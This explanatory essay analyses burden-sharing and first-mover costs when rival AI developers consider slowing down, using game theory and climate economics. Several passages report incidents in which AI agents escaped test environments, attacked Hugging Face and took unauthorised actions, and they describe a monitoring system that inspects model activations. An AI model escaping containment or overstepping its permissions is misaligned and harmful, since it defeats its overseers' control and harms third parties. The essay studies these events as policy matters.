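# Who Pays for Going First: Burden-Sharing and First-Mover Costs When Rivals Face a Shared Risk

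## Rivals, a shared risk and the problem of going first

Competing companies or countries sometimes create a danger that threatens all of them. Any one of them can try to reduce it by slowing down or spending more on safety. The one that does so loses time or money immediately, while everyone shares the benefit, and its competitors may cancel that benefit by carrying on as before. In 2026 this old problem became a practical one for the companies that train the most capable AI models.

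On July 28, 2026, employees of those companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff from Google. By August 2, 1,324 people had signed, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for *pacing*, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development.

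The statement contains no call to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. The signatories also disagreed among themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought having a plan was better than panicking. The signatures are therefore good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure, but much weaker evidence that pacing would work.

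Anthropic had made a similar case on June 4 in *When AI builds itself*. The company wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wrote that one lab could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change who the front-runner is. OpenAI gave a different answer that week, saying that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

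### The terms

*Unilateral risk reduction* is a step that lowers a shared risk, taken by one actor without a promise that rivals will do the same. OpenAI came close to an example in July 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI paused part of its training and slowed other development after its AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. It did this in response to its own accident, not in exchange for anything from competitors. Evidently a company can slow down alone for a while, but the signatories worry about whether it can do so for long enough to matter.

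The *first-mover cost* is what an actor loses, in absolute terms or relative to its rivals, by reducing risk before they do. A developer that pauses, for instance, may lose customers to a competitor's newer model. This differs from the "first-mover advantage" of business books, which is the gain from being first to market. *Burden-sharing* is the division of the costs of reducing a shared risk among those who could bear them. If developers and governments paid for inspectors to verify a slowdown, they would have to settle how much each should pay.

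A *public good*, such as clean air, is a benefit that nobody can be shut out of and that one person's use does not diminish. A reduction in the total risk everyone shares is also a public good. *Free-riding* means benefiting from a reduction in risk that others made sacrifices to achieve, as a developer would if it trained at full speed while its competitors' caution made an accident less likely.

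Economists study free-riding with an experiment called the public goods game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out in general form. In one version, ten players have $10 each, and each can keep the money or pay it into a pot. The organiser triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten, including those who paid nothing. If only one player pays, the pot grows to $30 and everyone gets $3, so she loses $7 and the other nine gain $3 each. If all ten pay, everyone ends with $30. But whatever the others do, each player is $7 better off keeping the $10.

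Climate policy is the older case of the same structure. A country that cuts its emissions pays for the cut itself, while every country benefits from slower warming, including those that cut nothing. Governments have decades of experience with this problem, both in treaties and in national measures taken outside them.

### Hobbes on the first performer

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Thomas Hobbes describes the first mover's position among people who have no government above them. He argues that each should give up some of his freedom for the sake of peace, but only if the others will too. Nobody is bound to disarm alone and become prey to the rest. If two such people exchange promises to be carried out later, "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will perform after", because words are too weak to hold back ambition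 and avarice when there is nobody to fear. Any reasonable suspicion therefore makes the agreement void. A common power that can compel both sides removes that suspicion, so whoever agreed to go first must do so.

In chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes considers the party that acts second. A character he calls the fool holds that it is reasonable for a man to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes disagrees, at least where the other side has already done its part. Nobody can survive a state of war without allies, and a man who cheats those who helped him has shown that he can't be trusted. Others would accept him as an ally only by mistake, and he cannot reasonably rely on that.

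The two chapters are in slight tension, because if the second mover has good reason to follow, the first mover has some ground for trust. Hobbes's answer is that people often fail to act on good reasons. He thought pride in keeping one's word was too rare to rely on, especially among those who pursue wealth or command. His reply to the fool also assumes that others will find out about the cheating and that the cheat will still need them afterwards, which may not hold. A company that gained a decisive advantage through secret training might neither be found out nor need the others afterwards.

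### Two games

Game theory separates two situations that Hobbes's account treats as one. Two developers, A and B, can each hold back or race. The four outcomes for A have traditional letters: both hold back (R, for reward), A races while B holds back (T, for temptation), both race (P, for punishment), and A holds back while B races (S, for sucker). In each cell below, A's payoff comes first, and higher payoffs are better.

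In the *prisoner's dilemma*, T is worth 5, R 3, P 1 and S 0:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 (R: joint restraint) | 0, 5 (S: A restrained alone) |
| **A races** | 5, 0 (T: A free-rides) | 1, 1 (P: joint race) |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B can reason the same way, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Each needs to know only its own payoffs to decide this. Mistrust doesn't cause the race, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

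The *assurance game*, or stag hunt, differs only in that R and T trade places:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 (R: joint restraint) | 0, 3 (S: A restrained alone) |
| **A races** | 3, 0 (T: A free-rides) | 1, 1 (P: joint race) |

Now A prefers to hold back if B does, perhaps because winning a race is worth little if the race may end in disaster. If one side races, the other still does better by racing too. Joint restraint and a joint race are therefore both stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

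Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 5*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so A does better on average by holding back if *p* is above one third. If holding back alone would be a catastrophe for the company, worth −5 instead of 0, the threshold rises to three quarters. A high first-mover cost can keep two developers racing even when both would rather stop.

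If A moves first and holds back where B can see it, the result depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, B takes the 5 and leaves A with nothing, so A's step is a sacrifice. It is futile in a single round, though repeated play gives A a chance to respond. In the assurance game, B holds back too, because that earns 5 rather than 3. A's visible first step solves the problem in this game, and A does not need to be generous to take it.

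### Which game are the developers in?

Axios ran the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) argue in *Racing to Ruin* that whether rivals face such a dilemma depends on how large the risk is. In their model, each of two firms advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm continues, there is some chance of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits forever.

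If B has stopped, A might consider another month of development, which would raise its future profits but carry some probability of ruin. If the gain is 3 percent and the risk 1 percent, A continues, as it would if B were still racing. This is the free-rider's reasoning from the first table. If the gain is 1 percent and the risk 3 percent, A would rather stop, provided B has stopped too, which is the reasoning in the second table. The same two companies could move from the first game to the second as their technology grows more dangerous, even if their motives stay the same. Part of the disagreement about which game they are playing is therefore about the size of the risk.

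The preferences that the companies' leaders state don't settle whether the companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh begin with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so." Amodei said that he would prefer that. A player in either game could honestly say the same, since even in the prisoner's dilemma players prefer joint restraint to a joint race, 3 to 1. The games differ in what a company would do once its rivals had stopped and it could pull ahead unseen. Anthropic's June text has evidence for both. The company expects that it would pause if others verifiably did, but it also calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", since whoever continues could inherit the lead.

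Those two statements are compatible if the word "verifiably" is the decisive condition. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms can observe each other instantly and perfectly, they never push the technology past the point where a firm facing a stationary rival would stop. If news of a stop arrives late, each firm prefers to stop second, and if the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes self-sustaining. Anthropic itself notes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

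The rivals may also face different payoffs. If A has the payoffs of the second table and B has those of the first, B races whatever A does. A knows this, so it races too and gets 1 instead of 0, although both would have preferred joint restraint. One committed free-rider, or one developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated, can be enough to keep a cautious rival racing.

### The players, and those who do not play

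The *frontier developers* are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In the United States they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their position changed quickly after the petition. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei published an essay on September 12 calling on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk joined the call the same day. Amodei later published a second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed on December 2 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's proposals for legislation in that essay include a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the design of their own successors.

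The US government could be Hobbes's common power for the American companies, and the signatories treated it as one when they addressed their request to Washington. But neither Washington nor Beijing has such power over the other country's developers, so the two governments still face the problem of the first performer. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, in Homeland Security Newswire, reports that President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. China has called the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", in the words of a headline in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

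How much the United States would lose by going first is disputed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the American *lead* (the time a rival would need to match an actor's current capability) at roughly six to seven months. A good part of Chinese companies' progress comes from following American models closely, so an American slowdown would slow them too. If this is right, a country in the lead would lose less by slowing down alone than the usual argument assumes. This applies less to a single American company, whose nearest competitors are much closer behind.

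The public shares the risk but takes no part in the race, and neither table includes it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, so even a monopolist continues until the risk to those profits outweighs the gain. People outside the firm would lose much more and would presumably want it to stop sooner. If so, ending the rivalry would still leave more danger than the public would choose. By the definition above, the public is also a free-rider whenever a developer slows at its own expense, although it never agreed to the risk.

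## What going first costs an AI developer

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of *pretraining* for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial in a race" whose leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. No rival had promised to wait too, so this is a fairly pure case of unilateral risk reduction. The delay has several costs, some of which could last much longer than six weeks.

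### The parts of the cost

The most obvious cost is delayed revenue. A developer that holds back a model keeps selling its older ones, so it loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, or more than $1.25 billion a week. If a new model would have raised sales by a tenth (an invented figure), a six-week delay would cost about $750 million.

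An earlier delay may have cost Anthropic more. In the summer of 2022, it had roughly 50 employees and a new chatbot, Claude, which it chose to keep testing instead of releasing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* puts the likely cost of Anthropic's decision at billions of dollars.

Safety work also takes people away from other projects. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). In the autumn it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and more than 100 others were due to follow (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said his company had paused a quarter of its production engineering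 projects during a security drive (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

Computing power is scarce too. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing ones (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company this short of capacity has to turn away more customers if it uses some of its computing power for safety monitoring.

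A developer that goes first may lose influence along with its customers and rank. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices "with more force". Lawmakers might also listen less to a company that falls behind. This loss of influence is very hard to measure, and companies have a reason to exaggerate it, since doing so makes staying ahead look like a duty.

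Part of the total is an *absolute* cost, which the developer would bear even if every rival waited too. Anthropic would still miss six weeks of sales from the new model and have to pay its security engineers. The rest is a *relative* cost, which arises only because rivals do not wait. An agreement to slow down together could remove the relative cost but would leave most of the absolute cost.

Costs also differ in how long they last. The company loses the weeks of sales once, but it pays for monitoring for as long as it runs. A customer who signs with a competitor may stay there for years. If both companies work at the same speed after the delay, the one that waited never regains the six weeks. The gap could widen if the rival uses its newer model to speed up its research.

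### What six weeks does to a lead

Suppose a developer leads its nearest rival by *L* weeks. If it waits *d* weeks and the rival waits *r*, its new lead is *L* − *d* + *r*. The table shows the new lead after a six-week delay. In the last column, the developer keeps making a third of its normal progress while it waits, so a six-week delay sets it back only four weeks.

| Lead before the delay | Rival carries on | Rival waits three weeks | Rival carries on, developer keeps a third of its progress |
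|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 4 weeks ahead | 7 weeks ahead | 6 weeks ahead |
| 4 weeks | 2 weeks behind | 1 week ahead | level |

If the rival carries on, the developer with the ten-week lead loses time but stays in front, while the one with the four-week lead drops to second place. The developer with the smaller lead therefore has the strongest reason to fear going first. It also gains the most from even a partial response, because it would stay in front if its rival waited three weeks. The last column is probably closer to real pauses than the first, because developers rarely stop everything. Mynavi News noted that Anthropic continued small-scale research during its delay.

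If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of a typical lead among the American companies. It uses up only an eighth to a quarter of their lead over the major Chinese developers, which Amodei put at rarely more than six to 12 months. This weakens the common argument that China is the reason an American company can't wait.

Each week of delay also loses more progress than it used to. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now loses as much of that kind of progress as a 12-week delay would have then.

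### Four slowdowns and what rivals did

Amodei later said that Anthropic had planned to release its Claude Mythos model in February 2026 but delayed wide access by four months to build safeguards against misuse (*Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026)). In April it announced a preview version that could find unknown software flaws and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Only about 50 partner organisations received access, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*. In an October post, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting (quoted in the software blog Tech Trenches, *Same Song, New Ticker*).

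Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, the day after Anthropic announced the restriction on Mythos. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Muse Spark at 52, one point below Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model (R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*), so the release did not put Meta ahead of Anthropic. R&D World also argues that a shortage of computing power probably influenced Anthropic's decision. If Anthropic lacked the chips to serve Mythos to everyone, it could not have earned some of the revenue it appeared to give up.

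OpenAI already had one reason to slow down after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On August 7 it gave a second, saying it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" hacking abilities under its own safety policy (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, said the company had paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, with no end date. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for the cost.

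Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to 刘. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, so the pause had little effect on customers in August. OpenAI was also already behind Anthropic in revenue, with $6.7 billion in the second quarter against Anthropic's more than $11.5 billion, and some of its investors were disappointed.

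Anthropic's immediate response to OpenAI's pause was that it did not need to slow down itself (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The trade publication PYMNTS headlined its story *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. But about two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training for several weeks, after its own models took unauthorised actions in tests. The two pauses probably overlapped, in which case each company lost less ground to the other than if it had paused alone. Any overlap resulted from accidents, and there is no sign that the companies arranged it.

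OpenAI paused training again in September 2026 after its agents escaped from a secure test environment a second time, according to Kahn's September 26 report in Fortune, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 four days before the report. In November, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". It didn't say how long the pause lasted or give a figure for the loss, so outsiders can't judge how large the loss was. In the same passage, it complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies kept to comparable standards. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

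**Anthropic in November.** Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay in model training. Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's *weights* (its learned numbers) from theft and to improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It also began an experiment in which, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable, though safety research is exempt (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

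The 14-day rule seems to set a developer back much less than the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If a new model makes their work 10 percent faster than the old one does, two weeks without it means losing about a day and a half of progress. The loss grows as models become better at research, which is also when the waiting period would matter most.

In September, Google's Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's call for pacing, but Google still released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A rival's verbal support therefore gave Anthropic no protection, although the releases don't show that Google sped up to exploit Anthropic's restraint, since it must have begun work on the models well before. Anthropic also had new products to sell after releasing Claude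 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so most of the commercial cost of its delay will come in 2027.

Earlier in the year, when Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause under certain conditions, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Since then, two companies have slowed important parts of their work for weeks and remained at the frontier, but nobody has tested the effect of a six-month halt.

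### The safety tax

A delay costs a developer once, while a *safety tax* is the continuing extra cost, or loss of performance, from making an AI system safer than it would otherwise be. Companies publish few figures on safety taxes.

The clearest example comes from OpenAI's August account of its new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each *token*, a word or piece of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this adds roughly 20 percent to the *inference* computing it monitors, meaning the computing used to run models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. The estimate applies only to monitored inference, not to all of OpenAI's computing. If half of the computing in a ten-week training run were monitored inference, monitoring would add 10 percent to the total, and the run would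 take 11 weeks on the same chips. A permanent overhead of this size could eventually add up to a longer delay than a single two-week pause. Constantin reported that OpenAI told customers it would not bill them for the overhead, so for now the company pays for it.

Part of a safety tax can fall on users as worse service. When Anthropic made a model of the Mythos class generally available as Claude Fable 5, it added safeguards that pass risky requests in biology, hacking and AI development to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that something like 5 percent of a user's ordinary requests trigger the safeguards, and that most of those requests are harmless. He still thought the tradeoff was worthwhile. Without the safeguards, Anthropic would not have released the model, and users would have had Opus for every request. The safeguards made it possible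 to end a damaging delay, so adding the worse service and the delay together as separate losses would overstate how much was lost to caution.

Both figures are rough, and neither includes the engineers' time or the effect of safety training on what a model can do. OpenAI's estimate also describes a new system, and the tax may fall as monitoring becomes more efficient or rise if more capable models need closer monitoring.

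### What restraint earns

Amodei thinks restraint has benefits as well as drawbacks for a company. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company shows that a safer practice is workable, and competition for staff and customers then pushes others to adopt it. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

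There is some evidence that rivals imitate a company that goes first. TIME reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies similar to Anthropic's after Anthropic introduced its own. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman soon promised the same, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But these steps are fairly easy to take, since publishing a policy does not shorten a company's lead. On the day Anthropic announced its six-week delay, OpenAI published an essay calling for shared standards but did not announce a matching delay. Mowshowitz adds that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

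He also doubts the recruitment story. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic know what the company likes to hear, so the reasons they give may mislead its competitors about what attracts staff. His larger objection is that when a company leads in order to set an example, its progress pushes others to race for capability. Amodei himself accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field". He also grants that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the argument that a company shouldn't slow down because it would lose influence.

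Anthropic's 2022 delay shows how uncertain these returns are. Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race, but one began anyway after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic did gain credibility among people who worry about AI safety, but it is hard to say whether this was worth billions of dollars. Amodei told TIME that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

### A rising share price

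Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. The shares rose 15.9 percent that day to $106.45, according to ABC News. A single day's price can't establish that investors reward restraint, or even that they think it costs nothing, because it doesn't show what the shares would have done without the delay.

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October 26 prospectus, which said it had chosen to postpone pretraining by more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading on November 30, which obliges funds that track those indexes to buy the shares. In the essay, Amodei also described how Anthropic was using Claude to build its own replacements for outside software,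 and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Some investors may have bought Anthropic because the essay made Claude look powerful, and ignored the six-week delay.

Critics think AI developers' warnings about risk are meant to help them commercially. In April, Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" had become another way of signalling "most powerful". Tech Trenches lists Anthropic warnings in 2026 that came close to a product launch or a financing step, and argues that the company presented one delay first as a risk to investors and then as safety leadership. It admits that it can't prove anyone planned the timing. The pattern is also weak evidence. Anthropic launched models in September and November, filed its prospectus in October and listed its shares in November, so almost any essay that autumn would have fallen near one of these events.

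His complaint about verification is harder to answer. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. 刘 reported that Chinese internet users raised a similar doubt about OpenAI's August pause, since a company could cite safety as its reason for pausing a training run that was going badly. The Tech Trenches author does believe Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

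The critics and Amodei agree that a reputation for safety is worth money. If they are right, a developer that goes first recovers part of its cost from recruits, customers and shareholders. But these people mostly see announcements, so until outsiders can check the dates, they will reward a company that only claims to have waited as generously as one that did.

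## When one actor's restraint lowers the total risk

A developer that waits may not make anyone safer. If its customers, chips or researchers go to a more careless company, the total risk could rise. In February 2026, Anthropic used a version of this argument when it weakened its pledge to pause. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) linked the change to the race between companies. Whether the argument is right depends on how much rivals would do in the company's place and how dangerously they would do it.

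### The replacement test

Suppose a developer gives up some activity, such as training runs or sales, and avoids risk *a* for each unit it gives up. Rivals take over a fraction *r* of that activity, the *replacement fraction*, and create risk *b* with each unit. The total risk then falls by *a* − *rb* for each unit the developer gives up, so restraint helps only if *r* is below *a*/*b*.

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 4, rivals are twice as dangerous as the developer, and the break-even point is *r* = 0.5. The table shows what happens if the developer gives up ten units, which avoids a risk of 20.

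| Rivals take over | Change in total risk if rivals are twice as dangerous (*b* = 4) | Change if rivals are equally careful (*b* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units (*r* = 0.3) | falls by 8 | falls by 14 |
| 5 units (*r* = 0.5) | no change | falls by 10 |
| 8 units (*r* = 0.8) | rises by 12 | falls by 4 |

If rivals are as careful as the developer, its restraint lowers the total risk whenever *r* is below 1, meaning that rivals replace less than all of what it gives up. If rivals slow down too, *r* is negative and the total risk falls by more than the developer's own reduction.

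The safer a company thinks it is than its rivals, the less of its work they can take over if stopping is to lower the total risk. A company that considers its rivals four times as dangerous should stop only if they would take over less than a quarter of its work. A reckless company is unlikely to raise the total risk by stopping, because its work moves to safer companies. Companies that believe they are the most careful can therefore most easily cite replacement as a reason to continue, and several rivals can believe this at once. If A and B each think the other is twice as dangerous, both may refuse to slow down, and at least one of them is mistaken.

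A developer can also make its activity safer instead of giving it up. Suppose it runs 100 units at a risk of 2 each, and extra safety work cuts the risk to 1.5 per unit but leaves time for only 90 units. Its own risk falls from 200 to 135. Even if rivals take over all ten lost units at a risk of 4 each, they add only 40, so the total still falls by 25. The replacement argument is therefore much stronger against a pause than against safety work that slows the developer slightly.

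### How efforts combine

The test assumes that the risks from different actors add up, but some dangers depend only on the most careful actor, or only on the least careful one. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished several such cases in 1983, and Scott Barrett applied the idea to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Suppose three developers put in 6, 2 and 1 units of safety effort, and the most careful one then raises its effort to 8.

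| How efforts combine | Protection before | Protection after | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed effort: the total counts | 9 | 11 | cutting carbon emissions |
| Weakest link: the lowest effort counts | 1 | 1 | a sea wall in which each resident builds one stretch |
| Best shot: the highest effort counts | 6 | 8 | deflecting an asteroid |
| Threshold: the total must reach 10 | none | full | a bridge, useless until it reaches the other bank |

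Misuse of AI is mostly a weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so strengthening the best safeguards further does little to protect the public. But while only one developer has a model capable enough to help, that developer's restraint lowers the total risk. When Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, it protected other people's software for as long as nobody else offered similar hacking abilities with fewer safeguards.

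Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people can't stop them, is harder to classify. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds up the risk from every lab, since any of them could lose control of a system. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that disaster strikes when someone crosses an unknown threshold of capability, so only the most advanced technology matters. Under that assumption, a pause by the second-place company doesn't change the current risk. A pause by the leader helps until a rival reaches the point where the leader stopped. If the leader is four weeks ahead and pauses for six, the frontier stays where it is for four weeks before a rival advances it.

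Discovering safety methods is closer to a best-shot problem. Once one developer has found a reliable way to detect deception in a model and published it, the others can copy it even if they did no such research themselves. But they still have to use the method, which makes misuse a weakest-link problem again. Climate economists have noticed a similar effect. Golombek and Hoel show in *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers* that when cleaner technology spreads between countries, cuts in some countries no longer obviously raise emissions in the others.

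A slowdown may also have to last a minimum length of time before it lowers the risk much. If a company needs three months to secure its model weights against theft, a six-week delay may achieve nothing by itself, while a second six weeks would achieve a great deal. An actor therefore has a strong reason to contribute if it expects others to supply the rest of the delay, and almost none if it expects to fall short alone.

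### Hoel's climate model

In *Global environmental problems*, Hoel (1991) worked out what happens when one country cuts emissions by more than its own interest requires. In his model, each country benefits from the total cut, but each further unit is worth a little less than the last. Each country pays only for its own cuts, and each further unit costs a little more. All countries choose at the same time, and every country except the leader selfishly cuts until the last unit costs as much as it is worth to that country.

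If the leader cuts more, each further cut is worth less to everyone else, so they cut less. They offset only part of the leader's effort, because their marginal cost falls as they cut less. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt 2003) gives the exact size of this response. For each extra unit that others cut, a country changes its own cut by *B*″/(*C*″ − *B*″), where *B*″ is the (negative) rate at which its marginal benefit changes and *C*″ is the (positive) rate at which its marginal cost rises. This value always lies between −1 and 0.

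Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, assign numbers to the model for a laboratory experiment with five countries. Without leadership, country 1 cuts 30 units and the other four cut 47 each, for a total of 218. For each of those four, the last unit is worth 500 minus the total and costs six times the country's own cut, and both equal 282. If country 1 raised its cut to 40 and the others stayed at 47, the total would be 228 and their last unit would be worth only 272, less than the 282 it costs. The four therefore cut 46 each instead, where the last unit's value and cost are both 276.

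The leader has added 10 units and the others have together dropped 4, so *r* is 0.4 and the total rises to 224. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so *a* and *b* are equal, and *r* is well below the break-even point of 1.

Hoel was nevertheless doubtful about unilateral cuts. He found that if countries negotiate afterwards, a country that has already cut its emissions bargains from a weaker position, and the final agreement may leave total emissions higher than if that country had waited. He also left aside the possibility that a good example changes what other countries want.

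In Hoel's model, the others relax their own restraint because the world has become safer, which is worrying for AI. Gan finds something similar when every lab must put 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5 percent. The labs respond by racing harder, raising the share they devote to making models more capable from 50 to 75 percent, so the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent. These probabilities are assumptions for a scenario, not forecasts, but the effect is plausible wherever companies hold back because of the danger. Hoel's model also leaves out competition for customers, which gives rivals another way to replace the activity that one actor gives up. Climate economists have tried to measure this effect as carbon leakage.

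### Why committing first can lower the total

Hal Varian showed in a 1994 model of public goods that a selfish leader can make matters worse by going first. Suppose two labs can pay for a shared safety institute. If nobody else paid, Lab A would spend $10 million and Lab B would spend $8 million, because beyond those amounts another million isn't worth its cost to them. If they choose at the same time, the stable outcome is that A pays all $10 million and B pays nothing, since A's spending already exceeds what B would have paid on its own.

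If A can commit first, it does better by announcing that it will pay nothing. B then pays $8 million, so the institute gets $2 million less than before. A saves $10 million and loses only the last $2 million of research, which was worth only slightly more than it cost. Varian proved that, with more general preferences too, the total is never higher when one side commits first than when both choose at the same time. With Sturm and Weimann's numbers, a selfish country 1 that moves first cuts 18 units instead of 30, and the total also falls, from 218 to 211.

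In Varian's model the damage comes from committing to give little, so this doesn't show that a generous first step is harmful. But a modest first step may add nothing to the total. If A gives $5 million, B adds only $3 million, and the total is still $8 million. For each dollar A gives, up to $8 million, B gives one dollar less, so *r* is 1 in that range. A raises the total only by giving more than $8 million. A developer that funds safety research its rivals would otherwise have paid for may be in the same position.

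Laboratory subjects only partly follow these predictions. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, an experiment based on Varian's model, confirmed that total contributions were lower when one person gave first. But some second movers punished stingy first movers by giving less than was in their own interest, so first movers gave more than predicted. Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) let players choose when to commit, and the players avoided the order that is harmful in Varian's model.

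Sturm and Weimann's experiment with 120 economics students is less encouraging for generous leaders. In the early rounds, leaders who moved first mostly made cuts close to what would have been best for the whole group. A few followers cooperated, but most exploited the leaders. A good example was evidently not enough when followers' incentives stayed the same.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

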